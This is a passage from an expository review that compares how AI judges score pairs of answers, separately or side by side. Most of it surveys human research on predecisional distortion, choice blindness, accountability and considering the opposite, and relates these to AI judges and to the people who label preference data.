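| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Every judge in the table did better with separate scores on the adversarial pairs and worse on the ordinary ones. A fifth judge, Llama-3.1-8B, did better with separate scores on both.

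The researchers then read 100 explanations that led to wrong pairwise verdicts on adversarial pairs. In 64 of them, the judge accurately described the weaknesses of the worse answer but picked it anyway. In these cases, the judge had identified the decisive flaw but given it too little weight, so telling it to examine both answers more closely might not have helped.

The two sets of pairs are not fully comparable, because the researchers scored single answers differently in each. On the adversarial pairs, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each, which produces fractional scores and few ties. On the ordinary pairs, they used the score the model wrote. Separate scoring may therefore have done worse on ordinary pairs partly because the scale was coarser. Seeing both answers together also hurt GPT-4o much less (2 points) than GPT-3.5 Turbo (16 points),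 so better judges may not have this weakness.

Scoring answers separately prevents position bias, but it doesn't guarantee that a judge will resist superficial features such as style. Li and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model that never sees two answers at once, on RM-Bench. It got 87.3% of pairs right when both answers had the same style, but only 70.6% when the worse answer had the more elaborate style. Style misled GPT-6 Astra far less, though it saw both answers together. It scored 91.8% and 90.1% under the same two conditions.

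The argument for showing a judge both answers is that scoring each one separately loses distinctions between them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs, both by scoring the answers separately and by comparing them directly. Separate scoring produced ties on 59.8% of pairs, and direct comparison on 3.9%. Separate scoring achieved 21.1% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would bring, while direct comparison achieved 61.2%. Both of these shares are somewhat higher because the data include 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer.

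When GPT-5 directly compared pairs of answers that had tied under separate scoring, its accuracy ranged from 66.3% for pairs with similar reference scores to 94.1% for pairs with very different ones. Separate scoring had therefore hidden even large differences that the same model could detect by direct comparison. The advantage of direct comparison was less reliable when the judge had to choose the best of four answers with a limited number of comparisons.

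## Do people also favour one option before they have compared?

Predecisional distortion is the habit of interpreting new information in favour of the option one currently prefers. Psychologists have measured it in mock trials and in choices of restaurants, gambles and apartments. People who do this usually look at both options but compare them unfairly, so it isn't quite the human version of single-sided praise. In some other experiments, people don't check the second option at all, and in others they give sincere reasons for a choice they never made.

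### Measuring a lean before the choice

It's hard to show that a rating is biased when no rating is correct. If a diner thinks the dessert menu favours restaurant A, nobody can prove otherwise. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, addressed this problem by comparing a control group with people who were choosing between two restaurants. The choosers rated new information as more favourable to whichever restaurant was ahead than the control group did. This happened both when the researchers had given one restaurant a head start and when a favourite emerged as the choosers went along.

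Russo, Meloy and Medvec (1998), in *Predecisional distortion of product information*, found the same with two made-up brands and fairly even information. People came to favour one brand, and this affected their later ratings even when they didn't have to choose. This predecisional distortion was roughly twice as large as the better-known distortion that follows a choice.

Miller, DeKay and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, used a design that makes the arithmetic easy to follow. They had 431 students choose between risky options involving money, song downloads, air miles, votes or years of a patient's life. In one of the money problems, students learned five facts about two urns of marbles, one fact at a time:

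| Order | Fact | Urn A | Urn B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prize for a winning marble | $32 | $20 |
| 2 | Chance of winning | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | Cost of a losing marble | $6 | $8 |
| 4 | Chance of losing | 23% | 12% |
| 5 | Chance of neither | 51% | 59% |

The prize strongly favoured A and the chance of losing strongly favoured B. The computer randomly swapped the order of these two facts, so some students began with a reason to prefer A and others with a reason to prefer B. By the end, everyone had seen the same five facts.

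After each fact, students rated how far that fact alone favoured either urn, on a nine-point scale where low numbers favoured A. They also said which urn was ahead. Another 84 students rated the same facts without choosing, and the urns had new names every time, so neither could build up a lead. If *c* is the control group's average rating of a fact and *r* is one student's rating, that student's distortion towards the leader is

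*d* = *c* − *r* if A is ahead,  *d* = *r* − *c* if B is ahead

For example, if the control average is 5.7 and a student who favours A gives a 4, the distortion is +1.7. If the student favoured B, it would be −1.7.

The average was 0.46 points on a nine-point scale. Miller and colleagues cite earlier averages of 0.43 for people choosing between two real wines and 1.37 for professional salespeople choosing between two imaginary restaurants. Although the students' average was small, the order of the facts had a large effect on their final choice. They chose an option 65% of the time when the first fact favoured it and 38% when the first fact favoured its rival.

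Small distortions can add up because each one strengthens the lead that produces the next. Russo (2018), in *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion*, describes the problem in terms of Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × strength of the new evidence

The rule requires people to judge the strength of new evidence independently of which option is ahead. Suppose someone thinks A has a 60% chance of being better, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and then sees three facts that favour neither option. Each fact should multiply the odds by 1, leaving the chance at 60%. If the person's leaning raises each multiplier to 1.2, the odds become 1.5 × 1.2³ = 2.59, or a 72% chance.

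### Does the distortion change the choice?

Miller and colleagues estimated how much of the order effect passed through the distorted ratings. The total effect was 1.53 on the scale of their statistical model, and 0.84 of that (55%) went through the ratings. The rest may have come from better memory for the first fact or from giving it more weight. This split is less certain than the order effect, because the researchers randomised the order of the facts but not the amount of distortion.

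Strongly distorted ratings don't always lead to strongly distorted choices. In the second experiment by Miller and colleagues, some students could see all the earlier facts while they rated each new one. Their ratings were distorted by an average of 1.16 points, compared with 0.41 for students who had to rely on memory, yet the first fact influenced the two groups' final choices about equally. The researchers suggest that students who could see everything reconsidered the facts before choosing, though the evidence for this was mixed.

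Differences in taste can't explain the order effect. A student who hates losing money might honestly see more in a $2 difference between losses than the control group did, but because the order was random, students with that taste were equally likely to start with either urn ahead. Taste is a more serious worry when the leader emerges on its own, since one taste could explain both why A took the lead and why the next fact seemed to favour A.

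DeKay's (2015) review, *Predecisional Information Distortion*, describes two answers to that worry. In experiments on choosing apartments, he and his colleagues also had the same people rate the information when they were not making a choice. Distortion still predicted their choices after accounting for those ratings. The researchers also included facts identical for both apartments, such as "tasteful, newly renovated interiors". People rated even these as favouring the apartment they currently preferred, though a taste for such interiors gives no reason to prefer either one.

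The effect extends beyond students. In a 2001 study, Carlson and Russo found it in prospective jurors weighing trial evidence. *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* reports substantial distortion in both professions, though significantly less among auditors.

The effect on choices is less consistent. DeKay reports that changing the order of information typically moves choices by 20 to 30 percentage points, but experiments with physicians found either that later information counted for more or that order made no difference. In those experiments, physicians read the early facts together and then answered one question, but they answered several questions about each later fact, which may have drawn more attention to it. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* adds that the amount of distortion researchers detect in medical diagnosis depends on the response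 scale.

### Praising the leader or marking down the rival?

A single rating of how far a fact favours A over B can't show whether someone is overrating A or underrating B. *Biased Predecisional Processing of Leading and Nonleading Alternatives* (2014) therefore introduced a way to measure each separately. According to DeKay, people choosing between two dry cleaners, backpacks or apartments overrated the option they were leaning towards and underrated the other by roughly equal amounts. Physicians choosing between two diagnoses mostly underrated the trailing one and hardly overrated the leader, perhaps because medical training teaches them to rule diagnoses out.

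When people chose among six restaurants, they overrated the leader, rated the runner-up about fairly, and underrated the others more the further behind they were. DeKay notes that this is an odd use of effort, because nobody needs to underrate the fifth-best restaurant to choose the best.

People in these experiments therefore do more than collect praise for a favourite. A judge with the same bias would write comparisons that cite evidence from both answers, but many would be unfair. Counting one-sided reasons would not reveal the unfairness.

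### Making people choose what they like less

If an early lead affects everything that follows, whoever controls the order of the information can influence the choice. *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which about 70% of people chose whichever brand the researchers had put ahead at the start.

In *Choosing an Inferior Alternative* (2006), Russo, Carlson and Meloy tried to make people pick an option they had ranked lower. In the first session, each participant chose between restaurants A and B. Participants who preferred A then adjusted a third restaurant, C, until it was just as attractive as B, so by their own judgments A was better than C.

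The participants returned two weeks later and chose between A and C, with the information reworded and put in an order designed for each of them. According to Perfors in *Making bad choices, again*, the attribute that most favoured the inferior restaurant came first, to give it the lead, and the attribute that favoured it second most came last, to leave a good final impression. To dilute the superior restaurant's best attributes, the researchers combined them with neutral or weaker ones. With this arrangement, 61% chose the inferior restaurant.

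In the control condition, where neither restaurant was given a planned lead, 41% of participants still chose the one they had ranked lower two weeks before. Many of them evidently had no firm preference between two imaginary restaurants, or their mood had changed. Compared with this control, the special order added about 20 percentage points. Not all of that increase can be due to distortion, because the design also took advantage of the last position and hid some of the rival's strengths.

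Participants who had distorted the information most were no more likely to think they had done so. They were also just as confident when they chose the inferior restaurant as when they chose the superior one. Russo reports that people's estimates of their own distortion, given right after a decision, are essentially uncorrelated with the actual amount. Asking people whether they compared fairly is therefore a poor way to find out.

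### Asking about only one possibility

Research on pseudodiagnosticity studies which evidence people ask for, rather than how they distort it. In 1979, Doherty, Mynatt, Tweney and Schiavo gave people two hypotheses and two facts, and let them look up two of the four relevant probabilities. The useful pair was the probability of the same fact under each hypothesis, but the overwhelming majority chose a different pair and drew conclusions from it.

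Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, repeated this with a story about an undersea explorer. The explorer finds a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle. It comes from either Coral Island or Shell Island, and each island has registered about 1,000 pots. A phone call to an island's museum reveals what percentage of its pots have one of the features, and the explorer can make two calls. The students peeled off two stickers from a table like this one:

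| Feature | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Curved handle | 52% | 58% |

A student who makes both calls to Coral learns that most of its pots have wide mouths and most have curved handles. That sounds like good evidence for Coral, but both features are more common on Shell. What matters is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the feature on one island divided by its probability on the other:

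- wide mouth: 61 / 66 = 0.92
- curved handle: 52 / 58 = 0.90

A ratio below 1 favours Shell. The islands started out equally likely, so if the two features occur independently, the odds of Coral are 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.83 to 1, which is a 45% chance that the pot came from Coral. Both calls to Coral supplied true facts about Coral, but a student who relied on them would pick the less likely island.

In the control group of 87 students, only 20% picked a matching pair on the first of four such problems, and 33% did on the last. Four stickers make six possible pairs, two of which match, so choosing at random would produce a match 33% of the time. The students began below chance and never rose above it, which suggests that they preferred non-matching pairs. Doherty and colleagues suspected that people find it easier to consider two facts about one hypothesis than one fact about two hypotheses.

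The students found out after each problem whether they had named the right island. Across the control group's first three problems, students got the right answer 59% of the time when they chose a non-matching pair, compared with 92% when they chose a matching pair. On the third problem, 41 students chose a non-matching pair and still got the right answer, and all 41 chose a non-matching pair again on the fourth. This is the closest human parallel to outcome-only training in these experiments, because a right answer reinforced the method the students had used even though it hadn't compared anything.

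Doherty and colleagues call the non-matching data "diagnostically worthless", which is a little too strong. Suppose a student thinks the frequency of wide mouths on Shell is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The average is 50%, so learning that Coral's figure is 61% should raise the chance of Coral to 61 / (61 + 50), or 55%. Guessing like this is sensible only when the student can't phone Shell for the actual figure.

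The results also don't separate two kinds of non-matching pair. Some students asked about both features on one island, but others may have asked about mouths on one island and handles on the other. The second group would have consulted both islands but still couldn't have compared them, like a judge who praises A's accuracy and criticises B's length.

### When judging something makes it look better

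Shoppers often examine one product without comparing it with its rivals. *The Brand Positivity Effect* (Posavac, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, 2004) named the tendency of people to judge a brand too favourably when they evaluate it on its own, and to prefer it as a result. If researchers pick the brand at random from a set and people still rate it above the rest on average, some of those people must be wrong, though any one of them may be right.

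Later experiments with 259 students and adult consumers linked the effect to selective thinking about the brand being judged. The effect was weaker when the setting led people to think of alternatives, and experts were much better calibrated than novices. *On the robustness of the brand positivity effect* (Posavac, Gaffney and Kardes, 2024) reports five experiments on whether impulsive people show the effect more strongly and how selective processing produces it.

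*Direct-Comparison Judgments* (Windschitl, Conybeare and Krizan, 2008) discusses a related finding that people tend to rate whichever item they are judging as better than the others when every item in the set is good, and as worse when every item is bad. Favouritism towards whatever is in front of us can't explain this finding, though it may seem to explain the previous one.

Both results follow if people give less weight to the items they are comparing against. Let *F* be the value of the item under judgment and *O* the average value of the others, with good things above zero and bad things below. Suppose that people give the others only 70% of the weight they deserve:

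judgment = *F* − 0.7 × *O*

If everything in the set is worth +3, the judgment is 3 − 2.1 = +0.9, so the item seems better than its equals. If everything is worth −3, the judgment is −3 + 2.1 = −0.9, so the item seems worse. This happens even if the person doesn't want the item to win or lose. Windschitl and colleagues showed experimentally that people's attention depends on when they learn which item to judge, and that changing this timing can reverse the usual bias.

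### Confidence that overlooks the loser

People can also use the evidence for both options to choose, but the evidence for only one to decide how sure they are. Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman tested this in *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision* (2012). Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, or which group of flickering bars was brighter, and then reported their confidence. The displays varied randomly from moment to moment, so the researchers could calculate how much each change affected the choice and the confidence.

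Participants' confidence depended on the evidence for the option they chose, mostly what they saw early in the trial. Evidence for the rejected option had almost no effect on their confidence. A participant could therefore pick the brighter group after seeing both, then feel very sure because it was bright, even if the other was nearly as bright.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, trained neural networks to classify images and estimate their own chance of being right. The networks developed the same bias, which the researchers attribute to the kinds of images used in training. When images vary in clarity, strong evidence for the chosen option is also a sign of a clear image, and answers about clear images are usually right. The bias could then cause errors mainly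 in laboratory displays where this link is absent. The experiments also concern decisions that take a second or two, and may have little bearing on how someone compares two essays.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In 2005, Johansson, Hall, Sikström and Olsson reported the best-known experiment on the reasons people give after making a choice. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuror's trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

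Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. Including those who later said they had suspected something raised detection to no more than 26%. The researchers called this failure "choice blindness". Many participants explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected a few seconds earlier, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

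He can't have chosen that face for its earrings, so he must have come up with the reason afterwards. The researchers also compared explanations of real choices with explanations of swapped ones and found them about equally detailed, emotional and certain. A listener therefore couldn't tell from the tone of an explanation whether it described the real cause of the choice.

This doesn't show that people always invent their reasons. Accurate and invented explanations can sound alike, so the similarity doesn't show how many of the ordinary explanations were accurate. The effect is also easier to produce with faces, because people find it hard to say why they like one. Nor does the experiment show that people chose before comparing, since a participant might have compared the two faces carefully and then forgotten which one they preferred.

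*Diverging Decisions* (2025), a study of jury procedures, warns that requiring jurors to give reasons may not improve their decisions, particularly if they do so after the verdict, because the same biases can shape both the verdict and the reasons.

### Memory and liking after the choice

People also tend to remember a chosen option as better than it was. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, a review, examines six experiments on memory for the plain facts about two options. In five of them, most of the distortion came from remembering the favoured option as better, and in only one did people mainly remember the rejected option as worse. Of the human habits covered here, this comes closest to one-sided praise. By contrast, when people rate two apartments while choosing between them, they overrate the leader and underrate its rival about equally.

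Some of these memory errors may begin before the choice. DeKay found that the distortion of information during a decision predicted what people later misremembered about the apartments. A judge who explains a decision from memory could therefore honestly report information they had distorted while deciding.

Researchers have also long believed that choosing changes how much people like things. In the classic experiment, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected item's goes down. Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that ratings can shift this way even if nobody's liking changes.

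Their argument depends on ratings being imprecise. Suppose someone values one poster at 6 and another at 5, but rates both at 5.5 on the first day. This person then chooses the poster they value at 6. On the second day, their ratings will on average be 6 and 5. The gap has grown from 0 to 1 only because the choice revealed a preference that the first ratings didn't capture. Chen and Risen confirmed this with people who rated everything twice *before* choosing. Their ratings also moved apart in favour of the item they would later choose.

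The objection undermines many of the older experiments, but not the general idea that choosing changes preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled studies designed to avoid the problem and still found the effect. The change may also start earlier than assumed in the classic experiment. *Where do our preferences come from* argues that preferences between equally liked items shift during the decision, depending on where people look.

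### Wishing, consistency or simply not looking?

Ziva Kunda gave the classic account of biased reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). People who want to reach a certain conclusion search their memory for support and choose rules of inference that favour it. But they can't believe whatever they like, because they also want a case that would convince an impartial person.

A desire for a particular option to win explains predecisional distortion less well. People have no reason to want one imaginary brand to beat another, and Russo reports that when a rival takes the lead, the distortion switches to favour the new leader. Someone who wanted the first brand to win would not switch so easily. People might still want their first impression to be right, but that is closer to a desire for consistency than to a desire for a particular winner.

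*The Goal of Consistency as a Cause of Information Distortion* (2008) compared three goals that might explain the distortion: saving effort, separating the options further to make the choice easier, and keeping new information consistent with old. The researchers tried to activate each goal without participants noticing, and also measured how active each goal already was. Both methods pointed to consistency. The second result matters because studies using subtle priming like this have often failed to replicate.

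Other evidence counts against the two rival goals. Bond and colleagues found distortion when people evaluated a single product, with no second option to separate it from. If people distorted information to save effort, paying them to be accurate should reduce the distortion, but Russo reports that payment increased it. The researchers attributed the increase to the good mood that the payment produced.

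People can form a one-sided picture without aiming for consistency, even unconsciously. DeKay describes network models in which influence runs both ways between facts and options. A good kitchen raises the evaluation of apartment A, the higher evaluation of A makes its next feature look better, and a negative link between the apartments lowers the evaluation of B. Repeating these steps produces a one-sided picture without any wish for A to win. Many standard theories of choice let influence run only from facts to options, so they can't produce this distortion. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, extend the idea of coherence to biased reasoning in general. They criticise memory-based explanations for grouping together very different processes, from selective recall to random noise.

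Coherence explains less of what the students did in the explorer and pot problem. They started with equal odds and had nothing to be consistent with, yet most asked for facts they couldn't compare. Limited attention explains this more simply, as it does for the good and bad sets that Windschitl and colleagues discuss.

Attention can't fully explain the bias either. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports three studies in which people could select which information to look at. Before deciding, they showed no tendency to look for facts that supported their favourite, and most described their search as balanced, but they still evaluated what they found in its favour. Since they had looked at both sides, their bias must have entered when they interpreted the evidence.

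## What makes people compare more evenly?

Even after seeing the evidence on both sides, people can interpret it in favour of whichever option is ahead. Expecting to have to justify their views or choices to somebody else, which psychologists call accountability, can make their thinking more balanced or, under some conditions, less balanced.

### Explaining before or after taking a stand

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes it worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017), a magazine for US federal managers, that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. For accountability to help, people must expect to answer to an audience they respect, must not know what that audience thinks, and must not feel pressure to defend something they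 have already said or done.

Without those conditions, people can avoid thinking hard by agreeing with an audience whose views they know, or by defending a stand they have already taken. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested this with 325 people and four political issues, including capital punishment and university tuition fees. Some participants expected their answers to stay anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them believed this person was liberal, some believed the person was conservative, and some knew nothing about the person's views. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, and half rated the policies first.

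Coders scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. An answer that called capital punishment barbaric and considered nothing else scored 1. An answer that weighed the horror of some crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. The averages were:

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a stand | Thoughts written after taking a stand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
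| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting an audience whose views they didn't know led people to write more complex thoughts if they hadn't yet taken a stand, and simpler ones if they had. When people didn't expect anyone to ask about their stand, taking one before writing had little effect on how complex their thoughts were.

Even the best group wasn't very even-handed. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated the share of each person's thoughts on the side with more thoughts. It averaged 75% for people who wrote for an unknown audience before taking a stand, 82% for anonymous participants who wrote before taking a stand, and 88% for people who wrote for the unknown audience after taking one.

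Participants who knew the audience's views and wrote first moved towards those views. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers were more liberal, they averaged 5.49 for a liberal audience and 4.37 for a conservative one, while anonymous participants averaged 4.80.

All the accountable participants knew about the conversation before they gave their opinions, so those who rated the policies first could have weighed both sides silently. The experiment recorded only what they wrote afterwards, so it has the same limitation as the counts of single-sided praise by AI judges.

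There is some evidence that accountability can change the judgment itself. Tetlock and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which accountable people paid more attention to all the evidence and relied less on their first impressions. Accountability could therefore help reduce predecisional distortion.

But considering more evidence doesn't always improve a judgment. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountability made people more easily distracted by facts that had little bearing on the question. If one error decides a comparison, a judge who feels obliged to discuss everything may give that error too little weight.

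### Rewarding the method or the result

An employer can hold people accountable for how they decide or for the outcome. Training an AI judge only on outcomes resembles holding people accountable for outcomes. With people, this policy has a well-known weakness, which Tetlock and Mellers illustrate with managers at the food company Heinz. The managers earned bonuses only if profits rose from the year before, so they produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company as a whole.

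De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) compared the two kinds of accountability in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, and found that process accountability improved judgment only in fairly simple tasks. De Langhe describes the experiments in detail in *Contingencies*. Students predicted how popular various simple mobile phones would be with elderly customers, and saw the true score after each prediction. The process group expected to be interviewed and graded on how well they justified their method, while the outcome group expected to be graded on accuracy.

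In the first experiment, each phone had three features that could take either of two forms. In the simple version of the task, each feature added a fixed amount to the score, apart from some random variation:

popularity = 1 + 3*c*₁ + 2*c*₂ + *c*₃

Each *c* is 1 or 0, depending on the form of the feature. In the complex version, the researchers transformed these totals so that phones with middling totals were the most popular. A phone with only the first feature scored about 7, and adding the other two cut its score to about 1. Whether a feature helped or hurt therefore depended on the phone's other features.

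In the second experiment, which used similar tasks, the process group's average error on the simple version was 2.46 points, 10% smaller than the outcome group's 2.73. In the third, which used only a simple task, the process group's average error was 1.38, 19% smaller than the outcome group's 1.71. The groups did not differ significantly on the complex version in either of the two experiments that included it.

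According to De Langhe, people who expect to describe their method look for a rule about what each feature contributes. Such rules help mainly when each feature has a fixed effect. In the simple task, the benefit was concentrated among students who scored lower on a reasoning test or described themselves as less inclined to analyse things. The other students apparently looked for rules whether or not they expected to describe their method.

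Judging two pieces of writing is often more like the complex version. A joke can improve one reply and ruin another, and bullet points that suit a recipe would look cold in a condolence message. A judge who has to defend a method might adopt a simple rule about jokes or bullet points and apply it where it doesn't fit.

These experiments had no group with neither kind of accountability, so they can't show whether process accountability improved judgment or outcome accountability made it worse. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) included such a group in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. Their participants learned to estimate how toxic a bug was from features such as the length of its legs. One group also had to explain 20 of its 250 practice estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them. The participants didn't know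 in advance which ones they would have to explain.

In a simple task with 110 people, those who gave explanations had an average error of 6.2 on new bugs, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't. The statistical test favoured the hypothesis that explaining doesn't improve accuracy over the hypothesis that it does, by about 11 to 1. In a complex task with 144 people, explaining had no clear effect on accuracy either, but it made people slightly less confident in the estimates they had just explained. The quality of their explanations was almost unrelated to the accuracy of their estimates.

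Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that outcome accountability may lower accuracy, which would make process accountability look good by comparison. They also suggest that 20 short explanations may not have been enough to change how people judged. All their participants earned money for accurate estimates, so even the control group had some accountability for outcomes. People in both sets of experiments judged one thing at a time, so the results are only indirect evidence about comparing two.

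Process accountability can also fail if people learn to put on a show of being careful. Tetlock and Mellers, writing about intelligence analysts, warn that it can become a bureaucratic ritual in which analysts spend their effort convincing superiors that their methods are rigorous. Combining process and outcome accountability is one way to limit this. For example, some financial firms reward traders for profits but punish them for exceeding risk limits, even if the trades make money.

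### Why "be fair" isn't enough

A specific instruction can work better than a general demand for good reasoning. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued that several biases arise because people don't think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested this in two experiments, one on how people interpret new evidence about social issues and one on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

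In one experiment, Lord and colleagues had people with firm views on capital punishment read research about whether it deters murder. They told some to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. The second instruction reduced bias more. Materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, without telling people to consider it, also worked better than asking for fairness.

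If participants were just trying to please the researchers, an instruction to be unbiased should have worked at least as well, because it makes the researchers' wishes even more obvious.

A better explanation is that people who want to be fair usually think they already are. Russo found that people are poor judges of their own bias, so they can't simply correct for it. Telling them to consider the opposite gives them something specific to do. For example, someone choosing between two essays could ask, "Would I still call this paragraph thorough if it were in the other essay?" If the answer is no, they called it thorough because they favoured the essay it was in.

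Asking for reasons on both sides is a similar technique, but it doesn't always help much. Researchers tried it with 239 professional judges and 372 lay judges in Swedish courts, who assessed whether a witness's previous conviction made the witness less credible. Giving reasons on both sides slightly reduced bias among the professionals and had no detectable benefit among the lay judges. Both groups had shown little bias to begin with, so there was little to correct.

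### Judges who write their reasons before ruling

Courts are a natural place to study written reasons because judges often have to publish theirs. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) describe two ways this requirement might improve decisions. Writing may make judges deliberate more, and knowing that others will read their reasons may make them follow the law more closely.

*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) reports three experiments with serving Chinese judges. In the first, some judges saw material designed to give them negative feelings about the defendant. This material had significantly less influence on judges who had to write their reasons before deciding than on judges who decided straight away.

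In the second experiment, Liu made judges deliberate for a period before they decided, and this reduced bias about as much as writing did. Writing may therefore work mainly because it delays the decision and gives first feelings time to fade. If so, writing quickly, or only to complete a form, might do very little to reduce a judge's bias.

In the third experiment, the judges delegated the writing of reasons, as many judges do with their law clerks, and this strengthened the bias. A judge who delegates no longer has to find out whether the decision can be defended, and may also trust that a clerk will find arguments for it.

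Clerks may well be able to justify biased decisions in legal terms, since judges can do it themselves. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) confirmed in experiments that factors outside the law can influence Chinese judges. They also found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify the resulting decisions, and rarely reveal the improper influence. Judges can therefore meet a requirement to give legally acceptable reasons and still be biased. Liu's first experiment suggests that the requirement helps more when judges must meet it before they decide.

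### When seeing both options misleads

People who judge options separately may miss qualities that are hard to assess without a comparison. In a 1996 experiment, Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

| Dictionary | Average offer when seen alone | Average offer when seen with the other |
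|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a fault. When people saw the two dictionaries together, they could tell that one had twice as many entries, which matters much more than the cover to someone who wants to look things up.

However, seeing two options together can make a small difference look important. Hsee and Jiao Zhang called this distinction bias in 2004. A customer who sees two good televisions side by side in a shop may notice that one has a sharper picture and pay a lot more for it. At home, with only one television, the customer might never have noticed the difference.

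Most people who use a chatbot also see only one answer at a time. If a judge prefers one of two answers because it is slightly more polished, the user may not benefit from that polish. But some differences matter even if the user wouldn't notice them. A person who read only the advice to keep basil in the fridge would have no reason to doubt it until the leaves turned black. Someone who also read the advice to keep it on the counter would at least wonder which was right.

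The value of side-by-side comparison depends on which differences it brings out. A judge can guard against distinction bias by first judging each answer on its own, then comparing the two, and finally asking whether the difference would affect the person who receives the answer.

### Choosing one or rejecting the other

Reversing the question can also draw attention to neglected evidence. In 1993, Eldar Shafir described two parents in a custody dispute. Parent A was average in every respect. Parent B had a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work, had minor health problems and led an extremely active social life. Some people decided which parent should get custody, and others decided which should be denied it.

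Of the people asked which parent should be awarded custody, 64% chose Parent B. If the wording of the question made no difference, 36% of the people asked which parent should be denied custody would have chosen B, but 55% did. Shafir proposed that people look for merits when they choose and for faults when they reject, and that Parent B had more of both.

The effect has not held up well in people, although the idea appeals to anyone who wants to correct one-sided praise, and it resembles prompts that ask an AI judge to pick the worse answer. Many Labs 2, a large international project that repeated 28 psychology experiments, tested the custody problem with thousands of participants and published its results in 2018. The share of participants who awarded custody to Parent B and the share who denied it to B added up to slightly less than 100%, compared with 119% in Shafir's study.

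Subrahmanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated a wider set of Shafir's problems with about 1,000 people in 2021 and found little support for his explanation. Their results better fit Douglas Wedell's rival proposal that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, and so give more weight to the differences between the options when they choose. If Wedell is right, asking which option to reject could make people compare less closely.

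Even if Shafir's effect were reliable, reversing the question would not by itself balance the comparison, because someone who looks only for faults in B can miss the same faults in A. Asking about the merits and faults of both options is more direct.

### Reasons from people who label AI answers

The people whose preferences train AI judges can also make one-sided comparisons. HelpSteer3's annotators had up to 50 words to justify each score, which is enough to make a point about each answer, but a word limit alone doesn't make them discuss both. Voters on the public site Chatbot Arena give no reasons.

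Researchers can still try to work out afterwards why people voted as they did. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, using step-by-step answers to 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena and 80 from MT-Bench. They scored the answers on 12 qualities and trained a statistical model to predict people's preferences from the scores. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors.

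In this analysis, an explanation was plausible if it sounded right, whether or not it was true. Plausibility's importance to voters could mean that they reward convincing mistakes, but correct explanations usually sound right too, so the analysis can't show how often this happened. AI models also supplied most of the scores. A voter's written reason would be more informative if it identified a particular step, because a reader could then check that step.

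Written reasons can help others check a label without making the label more accurate. HelpSteer3 had no group that only gave scores, so its data can't show whether writing reasons improved accuracy. Research on other tasks is divided. Hoffmann and colleagues cite experiments by Robert Ashton in which people judged more accurately when they stated their reasons, even without social pressure, but stating reasons didn't help the participants in their own study.

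When annotators write their reasons may matter as much as whether they have to write them. An annotator who enters a score and then fills in a box marked "justification" is in a similar position to the participants who took a stand before they wrote, whose thoughts became simpler when they expected an audience. Asking for an observation about each answer before the score would be an easy change. It would also help not to tell annotators which answer the company hopes will win, since they may otherwise lean towards it, as Tetlock's participants leaned towards the views of listeners whose politics they knew.

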